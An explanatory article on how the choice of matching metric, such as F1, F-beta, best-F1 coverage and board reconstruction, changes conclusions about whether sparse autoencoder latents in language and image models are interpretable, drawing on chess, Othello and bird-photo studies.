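# How the choice of matching metric shapes conclusions about whether features are interpretable

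## What is a dictionary feature, and what does it mean to call one interpretable?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It re-expresses that activity as a sum of a few units out of thousands or millions, and researchers hope each unit stands for something a person can recognize, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by looking inside them. Researchers use metrics to decide whether a unit matches a recognizable property, but common metrics measure different things, so the same set of units can score well on one and poorly on another. How much that matters depends on what the units are and what people mean by "interpretable".

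### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking for meaning in single neurons mostly fails in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer model and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. No sensible description covers all of these, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

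The leading explanation is superposition. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer with *n* neurons produces *n* numbers, which together form a vector in *n*-dimensional space. Only *n* directions in that space can be at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each property of its input its own direction and represent far more properties than it has neurons. However, these directions interfere with each other, so when one property is present, others look slightly present too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network with five properties and two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and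 at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so they interfere less. Each neuron in such a network is one axis of the space, and many properties have directions that lie partly along it, so the neuron responds a little to all of them.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in their review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive properties, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two properties, even though nothing is in superposition.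 This has some bearing on sparse autoencoders, because the usual argument for them assumes that there is a list of separate directions to find.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Suppose the list does exist. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover it from the model's activations alone. Let *x* be the activation vector at some point in the model. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard suite of evaluations for these networks, an encoder first computes

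$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

and a decoder then rebuilds the vector from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The vector *h* has one entry for each unit, or latent. To compute each entry, the encoder takes the dot product of *x* with that latent's row of $W_E$, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU). The latent fires if its entry is above zero. The decoder multiplies the latent's column of $W_D$ by that entry and adds the result to the reconstruction. A latent therefore has two parts, a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds to the reconstruction, and one can be right while the other is wrong. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width.

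Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by the constant λ. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one input, small. But L0 is a count whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it to determine which way to adjust the weights, and the sum of activations is used instead. The network could lower this penalty without making any latent inactive, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the columns at unit length. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* largest activations.

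Dictionaries vary greatly in width. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Width can overstate how many latents a dictionary uses, since about 65% of those in the largest one never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

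No term in the loss refers to a concept or a human reader. Researchers hope for interpretability as a by-product, but a low loss does not guarantee it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited width could hold one latent per data point. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it. Even so, the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error remains a standard test of a new dictionary, and the evaluation in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still includes it.

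### Features, concepts and the missing answer key

Width also changes what the latents respond to. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on the same layer and looked for latents that fire on base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The dictionary with 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. This division of one concept among several more specific latents is called feature splitting.

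Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a narrow dictionary summarizes a finer, ideal set of features, in which case splitting does little harm and may even be useful. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list splitting among the signs that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability once training optimizes for it strongly enough, but they note that researchers dispute whether splitting is a problem. In either case, whether a dictionary has a latent for base64 depends on the dictionary's width.

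Many papers call a latent a "feature", but the same word also names what the latent is supposed to find. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" to avoid this confusion. A true feature is a property that the model represents. A concept is a property that people have defined and can label in data, such as "this word starts with L".

A model's true features need not match human concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the properties of the input that humans understand, but hesitated because a protein-folding model may well rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They leaned toward defining them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. A human concept may also have no single matching feature. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggests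 that a model might represent "is the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A latent that tracked the lowercase letter perfectly would then look like a mediocre detector of the concept.

Settling such cases would require a list of the model's true features, and nobody has one for a real language model, so every score is a proxy. Human labels cannot replace that list because they record concepts rather than the model's features, and they are sometimes wrong even about the concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention a single latent that tracked the grammatical acceptability of sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels did.

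Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured quantity for judging whether a dictionary was good. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally match their own sense of which latents were interpretable. They settled for a combination of manual inspection, firing frequency, reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a more recent and larger toy model, generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so researchers can check a score against the true features. But those features have no meaning in human language, and researchers still need to argue that results about them apply to real models.

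### Four claims in one word

Calling a latent interpretable can mean that it fires only on a particular concept, that it fires on every case of that concept, that a person can describe what it fires on, or that the model uses it. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

A latent for Arabic script, which Bricken and colleagues examined in detail, shows that a latent can be fairly exclusive to a concept without fully covering it. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 25% at the faintest activations and 98% at the strong ones, so any single figure for exclusiveness depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. In several examples, the latent did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a second Arabic latent fired there instead. When the model's tokenizer splits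 an Arabic character into pieces, the latent typically fires only on the last piece.

To show that the model uses the latent, the team subtracted the latent's contribution from the layer, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. This is independent evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues took more care to show that a feature fires only on its concept than that it fires on every instance of it, because they wanted to rule out polysemantic units. Templeton and colleagues made a narrower case. For the latents they examined in Claude 3 Sonnet, they set out to show that the concept is present when the latent fires, and that changing the latent changes the model's behavior accordingly. Neither claim covers cases where the concept is present but the latent doesn't fire.

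Those cases are hard to notice by inspection. As Tian, Tian and Hu observe in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a reader who studies the texts on which a "harmful requests" latent fires learns nothing about the harmful requests on which it doesn't. They had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's own examples, then counted how often the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of their descriptions, 82 (only about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. But they had already excluded nearly four fifths of their original sample because those latents fired too rarely to test or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, so the 6% is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

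Average coverage also fell as dictionaries grew wider. Splitting alone doesn't obviously explain the fall, because the new texts imitate each latent's examples, however narrow. One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover and a more specific latent fires instead.

Whether a person can describe a latent depends partly on the person. The latent that fires on base64-encoded text followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. A less patient reader would have concluded that the latent was uninterpretable. Even a patient reader may be unable to describe some true features. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, but they allow for concepts that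 have no natural description in human terms.

### Counting hits and misses

The two claims about when a latent fires are the easiest to measure, provided someone has labeled which tokens carry the concept. Suppose 10,000 tokens in a million carry it. Latent A fires on 3,000 tokens, 2,950 of them correctly. Latent B fires on 20,000 tokens, 9,000 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the concept is present, and it measures how far the latent fires only on the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the latent fires, which is the coverage discussed above (Tian and colleagues call their version sensitivity). F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in their harmonic mean:

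$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| | Fires on | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 3,000 | 2,950 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Latent B | 20,000 | 9,000 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A latent that fired on all million tokens would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. Their ordinary average is about 0.5, which would overstate how good this useless latent is, while its F1 is about 0.02.

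*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that plain accuracy, the share of all tokens that a latent classifies correctly, is misleading because latents are inactive far more often than they are active. In the example, latent A classifies 99.3% of tokens correctly and latent B classifies 98.8% correctly. A dead latent, which never activates, scores 99.0%, higher than latent B.

The counts are also consistent with more than one explanation of what each latent represents. Latent A might be one of several latents that divide the concept among them, each nearly perfect on its own share, as the base64 latents seem to do. It might equally be a single detector that misses seven cases in ten for no identifiable reason. Latent B might be noisy, or it might cleanly track a broader property, with the labeled concept making up a little under half of it. A ranks as more interpretable by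 precision, while B ranks higher by recall and F1.

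## What does the best-F1 rule reward, and what does it miss?

F1 compares one latent with one concept. A dictionary may have thousands of latents and a concept list hundreds of entries, so researchers need to reduce a table of F1 scores to a single number. Best-F1 matching pairs each concept with the latent that has the highest F1 for it, then averages those scores. The result depends on choices that have little to do with the latents: how heavily misses count relative to false alarms, how strong an activation must be to count as firing, how common each concept is in the test data, and which concepts are on the list.

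### From one pair to a whole dictionary

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use the rule to compare dictionaries for image models with human labels, including 312 attributes of birds in photographs. They first turn each activation into a yes or a no, counting anything above zero as firing. They then compute F1 for every pair of latent and attribute, keep the highest-scoring latent for each attribute, and average the winning scores. If $z_l$ records the inputs on which latent *l* fires and $y_c$ records the inputs that carry concept *c*, the score over *C* concepts is

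$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max_{l} F_1(z_l, y_c)$$

The best-F1 rule picks a latent for each concept independently, so it can pick the same latent for several concepts. To adapt an example from Klotz and colleagues, a latent that responds to yellow could be the best match for "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

Under best-F1 matching, latents that are not the best match for any concept have no effect on the score. A dictionary with one perfect latent for each listed concept and ten thousand meaningless ones would score 1. Adding latents to a dictionary can therefore never lower its score, and some of a wide dictionary's gain may come from chance matches. *SynthSAEBench* instead pairs each latent with its best-matching true feature and takes the mean F1 over latents, so every poor latent lowers the result.

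### The price of a miss

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write F1 in terms of counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of hits (tokens on which the latent fires correctly), *FP* the number of false alarms, and *FN* the number of misses. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally and leaves out tokens on which the latent is correctly silent. Latent A from the earlier example has 2,950 hits, 50 false alarms and 7,050 misses. Latent B has 9,000 hits, 11,000 false alarms and 1,000 misses. B makes more errors in total, but it has about three times as many hits, so its F1 is higher (0.60 against 0.45).

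The equal price is a convention. A more general score, F-beta, has a parameter β that sets the weight of recall against precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 0.5, a false alarm counts four times as much as a miss, and the order reverses, with A scoring 0.67 and B scoring 0.50. The two latents tie at a β of about 0.73.

The right setting depends on what the latent is for. If a researcher wants to infer from a latent's firing that the concept is present, A is much better. If the researcher wants a detector that rarely misses a harmful request, B is better, and a β above 1 would give recall more weight. Klotz and colleagues use F1 when they match a single latent to an attribute, but recommend β = 0.5 when several latents can share one, because together the latents can cover examples that each one misses. In their example, F1 and β =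 0.5 select different latents for the same attribute.

The choice of β also affects which dictionaries look good. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested whether latents from Gemma Scope, a large public collection of dictionaries, could identify a word's first letter. Latents in sparser dictionaries (those with a low L0) had high precision and low recall, and latents in high-L0 dictionaries had the reverse. Many were extreme in one direction or the other, so the study used F1. A score that put more weight on precision would therefore tend to favor sparser dictionaries.

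F1 also depends on how sparse the dictionary is. Chanin trained dictionaries of five designs on synthetic data with known true features, with target L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, F1 against the true features fell steadily in four of the designs, and in the fifth it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. F1 fell because latents in a denser dictionary fire more often when their feature is absent, which lowers precision. A score that compared only the latents' directions with the true ones stayed high or rose gently over the same range. Tuning L0 by F1 would therefore lead to a sparser dictionary than tuning it by the direction score.

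### Where the threshold goes

Counting every activation above zero as a firing ignores how strong the activation is. Suppose half of latent B's 20,000 firings are faint, and only 1,000 of the faint ones are correct. Excluding the faint firings leaves 10,000, of which 8,000 are correct. Precision and recall are then both 0.80, which raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.80.

Keeping a group of faint firings raises F1 only if the share of them on tokens that carry the concept is more than half the current F1. F1 is twice the number of firings on concept tokens, divided by the number of firings plus the number of concept tokens. If a latent also fires on *n* more tokens, and a share *p* of them carry the concept, the numerator grows by 2*pn* and the denominator by *n*, so the score rises only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that when a classifier outputs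 accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 it can reach.

This means F1 penalizes false positives less when the detector is poor. Latent A, with an F1 of 0.45, would score higher if it also fired on any group of tokens in which more than about 23% carried the concept. Its firing would then be weaker evidence that the concept is present, yet it would rank higher. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the probability threshold that maximizes F1 is never above one half, and it is well below that for a concept that is hard to detect.

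The term "coverage" for the best-F1 average comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a study of board games by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024). They searched over both latents and thresholds, trying ten thresholds for each latent, from zero to 90% of its maximum activation. The best threshold was usually zero, 10% or 20%.

As written, their formula picks a separate threshold for each concept. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also reports coverage, but it uses the single threshold that gives the best average across the whole dictionary. Picking a threshold for each concept can only give an equal or higher score, so two coverage figures may not be comparable.

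### Rare concepts and common ones

The useless latent that fires on every token has an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the share of tokens that carry the concept. That was 0.02 in the earlier example, but it is 0.67 for a concept on half of all tokens. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by always predicting yes. A dictionary with one latent that is almost always active therefore scores at least about 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is high for common concepts.

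A concept's rarity can also reverse the ranking of two latents. The table compares latents A and B as only the concept's frequency changes. The share of the concept's cases on which each latent fires stays fixed, as does the share of other tokens on which it fires by mistake.

| Share of tokens with the concept | F1 of latent A | F1 of latent B | F1 of a latent that always fires |
|---|---|---|---|
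| 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Latent B fires by mistake on about 1% of the tokens that lack the concept. When the concept is rare, as it is in ordinary text, these mistakes far outnumber its correct firings. When half the test examples carry the concept, the mistakes barely lower its F1, and B looks nearly perfect. Balanced test sets are often convenient to build, but they give latents like B a large advantage.

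Lipton and colleagues argue that averaging scores over concepts gives more weight to rare concepts in practice, even though it appears to treat all concepts equally. Scores on common concepts are high whatever the classifier does, while scores on rare concepts can range from almost zero to one, so most of the difference between two classifiers comes from the rare concepts.

### Chess and Othello as a test bed

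Coverage requires labeled concepts that the model plausibly represents, so Karvonen and colleagues used small language models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello from written game records. The chess model trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The Othello model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Earlier studies had found that both models keep track of the board internally, even though they never see one.

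The rules of a game determine the board after any sequence of moves, so a program can label every position exactly. The main chess list has 768 concepts, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a knight on f3". A second chess list covers strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check. The Othello list has 128 concepts. For each game, the team trained more than 500 dictionaries, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations from the sixth of the model's eight layers.

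They also proposed an alternative to coverage, board reconstruction, based on the idea that interpretable latents tend to have high precision but not necessarily high recall. On 1,000 games, they label each latent with every concept it predicts with at least 0.95 precision. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a concept is present whenever any latent with that label fires. They then compute F1 between the predicted and real boards at each position and average over positions.

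Here, latent A qualifies with a precision of 0.98, while latent B, with a precision of 0.45, contributes nothing despite its higher F1. A's poor recall may not matter if other latents cover the cases it misses. Suppose three latents each fire on a different 30% of a concept's cases and never fire when the concept is absent. Each has an F1 of 0.46, but together they have a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95.

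The table gives the best scores for board state. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labeled data to read a concept from a model's activations. The random-weight model has the same architecture as the trained one but has not been trained.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
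| Dictionary, random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best chess dictionary has mediocre coverage but can reconstruct most of the board. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this gap to the many latents that represent a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. When such a latent fires, both pieces are almost certainly there, so it helps reconstruct two squares. But it misses every position with only one of the two, so its F1 for either piece is low. A separate breakdown by concept in the same paper gives lower best scores for board state, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

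Reconstruction gives the higher score, but that doesn't make it more accurate. The 0.95 cutoff is a choice, and the team warns that another way of recovering the board might give qualitatively different results. Reconstruction also doesn't penalize a dictionary for needing very many latents to describe one square, which might well be a problem for a person trying to read it.

Both scores can also be high because much of the board is easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues trained a dictionary on the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board, and it still reached 0.52 on board reconstruction. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so the length of the game record is enough to guess much of the position. When the team stopped counting pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. A linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98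 when they left out those pieces and the empty squares. For this reason, the results in the table leave out pieces on their starting squares.

Coverage has the same problem on the strategic concepts. For "the player to move has a queen", the best latent scored 0.96 on the trained model and 0.93 on the random-weight one. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so the move number alone is a good clue. For "the player to move can give check", the scores were 0.54 and 0.52. If a check were available in about 35% of positions, a latent that always fired would score 0.52, which may fully explain the random-weight result. By contrast, coverage of "the player to move is in check" was 1.00 on the trained model and 0.13 on the random-weight one. Only a comparison with a random-weight model can show that a concept's score reflects something the trained model has learned.

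Similar shortcuts probably exist in ordinary text, where a word's position or spelling may reveal a concept. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no equivalent of the starting-square control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed for their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

### Where coverage and reconstruction rank differently

The two scores don't always conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on both scores than those with 4,096, a difference that the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity did not show. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used both scores to test a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. On the chess model, the design scored about as well as older ones on both when L0 was 150 or less, and somewhat worse at higher values. The paper suggests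 that the high L0 may be the problem, since the model's activations have only 512 dimensions.

Some concepts score higher on coverage and others on reconstruction. The best chess dictionaries scored 0.54 on coverage for "can give check" but only 0.27 on reconstruction, because few latents predict an available check with 95% precision. For the right to castle, the best scores were 0.82 on coverage and 0.98 on reconstruction. Coverage favors a single latent that is moderately good, while reconstruction favors a set of narrow latents that are rarely wrong.

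Cao and colleagues applied both scores to dictionaries for the Othello model, drawn from a grid of 516 that varied in design and settings. They mainly wanted to detect illegal moves, but they needed a fair way to choose dictionaries for the comparison. They stress that coverage and reconstruction are "different tasks". Coverage measures whether some single latent tracks each concept, while reconstruction measures whether the board can be recovered from all the labeled latents together. Their reconstruction score pools every square of every position into one F1, whereas the original averaged over positions.

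Across these dictionaries, coverage never rose much above 0.5. Among eight dictionaries of different designs with roughly equal L0, reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Sparsity can't explain most of that spread, although differences in training might. Cao and colleagues plot both scores against L0 but don't identify any pair of dictionaries whose order differs between the two scores. To choose the best settings for each design, they averaged coverage and reconstruction with two measures of fidelity, weighting all four equally. Different weights could change the resulting ranking.

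*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) scores chess models both ways, and its results include clear reversals. The units are the models' own neurons, not the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so the results are better evidence about the two scores than about dictionaries. Most of the models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains several small networks and only some of them run on each token. Each pair of rows below is a reversal.

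| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Switch with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet-HD | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet-VD | 0.283 | 0.482 |

In every pair, the lead on coverage is only 0.006 to 0.023, which another training run might erase, while the lead on reconstruction is at least 0.09. The table is therefore weaker evidence that the two scores contradict each other than it first appears. It is better evidence that models can have nearly the same coverage even when their reconstruction scores clearly differ.

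The first pair also suggests why. Giving the experts a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. Neurons that fire less often are more likely to pass a strict precision test. Reconstruction also improved a good deal, but the best single neuron for each concept was no better than before. Someone judging by coverage alone would have concluded that the change did nothing for interpretability, while Yang and colleagues, who also looked at reconstruction, concluded that it made the features more interpretable.

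### What a low score can mean

A dictionary may get a low F1 for a concept because the model represents that concept poorly. The best chess dictionaries reached a coverage of only 0.38 for forks, in which one piece attacks several others at once, and 0.33 for pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. But linear probes trained on labels reached only 0.68 and 0.67. Probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 kinds of concept that Karvonen and colleagues tested, which suggests that the model does not represent those concepts linearly. Shi and colleagues conclude that a probe helps distinguish a poor dictionary from a concept that the model represents only weakly.

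Measuring coverage relative to the probe's score can reverse a comparison. The dictionaries had slightly lower coverage on forks (0.38) than on the positions of pieces (0.41), but as a share of the probe's score they did better on forks (56% against 42%).

Klotz and colleagues use probes in the same way, as an upper bound, and all of their dictionaries fall well below it. But the bound is only approximate. On the random-weight chess model, the best latent for "has a queen" scored 0.93, above the probe's 0.85. A probe may also score low because the model represents the concept in a form that no linear classifier can read, so a low score does not prove that the concept is missing.

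Sometimes the problem is how researchers worded the concept. In the first study of the Othello model's board representation, only a nonlinear probe could read it. Linear probes later succeeded when the labels described each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. The chess model was similar. A perfect latent for "my disc is on c4" would match "a black disc is on c4" only on Black's turn. If researchers had written their list in terms of black and white and tested positions from both players' turns, the same latent would have looked poor.

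Coverage scores also depend on the number they are divided by. The scoring code that Cao and colleagues used has 192 entries for Othello, because each of the 64 squares can be mine, theirs or blank. It ignores the blank entries when looking for matches but still divides by 192, so the highest possible coverage is 128/192, or 0.67. They left this uncorrected to keep their figures comparable with the 2024 ones. If the original Othello score of 0.52 uses the same divisor, the average over the 128 entries that count is 0.78.

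The opposite problem arises when a latent tracks a concept that nobody listed. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate a chess latent that fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. A chess player would recognize this concept at once, but it isn't on the list of strategic concepts. The nearest listed concept is "the player to move can capture the opponent's queen", and a latent restricted to rooks would miss captures by every other piece. The latent would add nothing to coverage unless it were the best match for some listed concept.

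Many of the latents that receive no credit don't deserve any. Karvonen and colleagues found that a large number simply respond to surface details of the game record, such as particular characters. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents in image models capture low-level or background properties that matter to the model but that no one has labeled. Coverage gives all of these latents zero credit, just as it would a latent that fires at random.

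## Must each latent have exactly one partner?

Best-F1 matching allows each concept only one latent, which puts a dictionary that splits concepts at a disadvantage. Suppose dictionary X has one latent that fires on photographs of terriers, one that fires on hounds and one that fires on all other dogs. Each covers a third of the dog photographs and never fires on anything else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. If a photograph is classified as a dog whenever any of the three fires, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. Dictionary Y has a single dog latent with a precision and recall of 0.7, so its F1 is 0.7 under either rule. Y therefore scores higher than X if each concept gets one latent, but lower if a concept can have several.

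Y is better for monitoring a concept with a single latent, but X is better for someone who can find all three latents and combine them.

The same problem comes up when researchers compare two dictionaries with each other instead of with human labels. If one training run produces a single dog latent and another produces three, one-to-one pairing leaves two of the three without a proper partner.

### Building a group of latents for each concept

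Klotz and colleagues build each group of latents greedily because trying every possible group would take far too long. They start with all the images that contain a concept and choose the latent that matches them best. They then remove the images on which that latent fires and choose the latent that best matches the remaining images. The group counts as firing when any of its members fires. They stop adding latents when another would not raise the group's F1, or when the group reaches a size limit, three by default.

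Crossing off images steers the procedure away from latents that repeat each other, but the procedure can still go wrong if its first choice is too broad. Suppose dictionary X also has an animal latent, which fires on every dog photograph and on an equal number of other animal photographs. Its F1 for dogs is 0.67, higher than the terrier latent's 0.5, so a procedure that selects by F1 takes it first. No dog photographs then remain, and the group's F1 stays at 0.67. If the procedure instead selects with β = 0.5, which favors precision, the terrier latent scores 0.71 and the animal latent 0.56. The procedure then collects the three narrow latents one by one and reaches an F1 of 1.0. Klotz and colleagues saw something similar on real data, where selecting by F1 gave a better first latent but stopped improving sooner.

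A group can match a concept by chance more easily than a single latent can, and a wider dictionary offers more groups to choose from. The team therefore ran the same procedure on an untrained dictionary with random weights and subtracted its score from the trained dictionary's. This correction matters when comparing dictionaries of different widths, because the untrained dictionaries' scores rose steadily as width increased from 128 to 4,096 latents.

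The team tested dictionaries for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on the bird photographs and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They compared four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each image, and BatchTopK applies that limit on average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka is the nested design described earlier.

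Groups chosen with β = 0.5 generally scored highest, and groups beat single latents in all four designs. Adding latents helped only if the procedure chose them to complement each other. For a Matryoshka dictionary with 256 latents on COCO, greedy groups of up to ten scored 0.34, while the ten latents with the highest individual F1 together scored 0.08. Large groups were rarely needed. When the team raised the limit to 20 for one bird dictionary, half of the 312 attributes needed five latents or fewer.

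In one case, the matching rule determined whether wider dictionaries looked better or worse. With CLIP and the bird attributes, the group score for JumpReLU dictionaries dipped at 256 latents and then rose steadily up to 4,096, while the single-latent score slowly fell. Width therefore appears to help if three latents are allowed per attribute, but to hurt if only one is. Splitting would produce this pattern, since it spreads an attribute over more latents without removing it from the dictionary.

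### Changing one thing in a picture

A latent can match a concept just because the two tend to occur together. In one TopK dictionary, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. The bird set has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute changes, such as a solid breast becoming spotted. The COCO set has 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object disappears.

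If the latents matched to "spotted breast" track that attribute, they should start firing after the edit, and those matched to "solid breast" should stop. For each pair, a group gets +1 if it goes from silent to firing, −1 if it goes from firing to silent, and 0 otherwise. TAPAScore is the average response for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Its maximum is 2 on the bird set and 1 on COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

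For TopK dictionaries on the bird set, the matching score and the perturbation score moved in opposite directions. With CLIP, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. Latents in the wider dictionaries better predicted which photographs carried an attribute but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. This may be because a bird's attributes correlate with its species. A latent that detects a species would match several of that species' attributes, but it might not respond when an edit changes only the breast.

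Among the other designs on the bird set, the two scores rose and fell together for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. JumpReLU's perturbation score stayed roughly level for groups of latents, but for single latents it fell at widths above 512. On COCO, matching improved with width in all four designs before leveling off. The perturbation score also rose at first, but then declined for TopK and BatchTopK, and for JumpReLU only at the largest width. Matryoshka's perturbation score kept improving up to 2,048 latents, though its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the declines were mostly milder, and on the bird set Matryoshka reached its best perturbation scores at the largest widths.

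Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate widths offer the best trade-off. This may not carry over to language models, whose dictionaries are often far wider than 4,096 latents and are trained on much more varied data. On the bird photographs, reconstruction error on test images grew with width for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which they attribute to overfitting.

The edits are also imperfect. The team rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter and rejected about 11%. Latents matched to attributes that an edit should have left unchanged still switched on or off 21% of the time on the bird set and 12% on COCO. The team considers this drift low, and random switching in both directions would largely cancel out in the score. But the drift makes a single latent's response to a single edit weak evidence.

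### Scores that an untrained dictionary can pass

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether each metric could distinguish trained dictionaries from an untrained one and from random activations. Their matching scores fell clearly in both cases, even without the baseline subtraction, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three metrics from earlier work did worse:

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
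|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | How similar the images that strongly activate a latent are to each other | Barely changed on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well a trained predictor can relate latents to labeled attributes | Barely changed on the bird set, but did distinguish them on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images that are close together in the model stay close together in the dictionary's code | Fell for random activations, but was higher for the untrained dictionary than for trained ones |

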